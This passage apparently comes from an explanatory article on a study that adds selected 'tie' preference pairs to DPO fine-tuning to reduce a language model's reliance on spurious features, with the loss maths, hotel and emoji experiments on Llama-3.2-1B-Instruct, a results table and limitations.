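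Ties are meant to correct a problem that adding ordinary data can't. The spurious feature can predict the winner directly or correlate with a core feature that does, and both relationships depend on the mix of pairs, not their number. In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers found that in a simplified model of direct preference optimisation (DPO), reliance on the spurious feature persists even with unlimited data from the same source.

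Some ties are more useful than others. If m is the difference between the rewards that the model gives the two answers, the loss on a tie, averaged over both possible winners, is

−½ · [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is lowest when m = 0, and its slope is ½ · tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 0 therefore has no effect on the model's training, and the slope at m = 4 is about twice the slope at m = 1. Moya and colleagues first train a model without ties, then select the ties whose m is furthest from zero. They prove that, under certain assumptions and when the ties have little total weight, this is the best selection rule that uses only m.

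They tested the rule by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with DPO. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, apart from some noise, while seven other details, such as the building's age, only correlated with quality. In the other task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, which usually contained more emojis in the training data. The test data reversed both correlations.

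| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | Selected ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

Using more ties helped, but the choice of ties mattered about as much. In the hotel task, 300 well-chosen ties helped more than 750 random ones. The advantage of choosing ties carefully shrank as the selected set approached the whole pool, at which point the two methods use the same data.

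These experiments add varying numbers of corrective pairs to a fixed set of ordinary ones, so the share of corrective pairs and the total number of pairs change together. They also rely on a program that can change the spurious features without changing the quality of the answer. This is easy with emojis and the details of invented hotels, but harder with flattery or vagueness, because removing them may also change the answer's quality.
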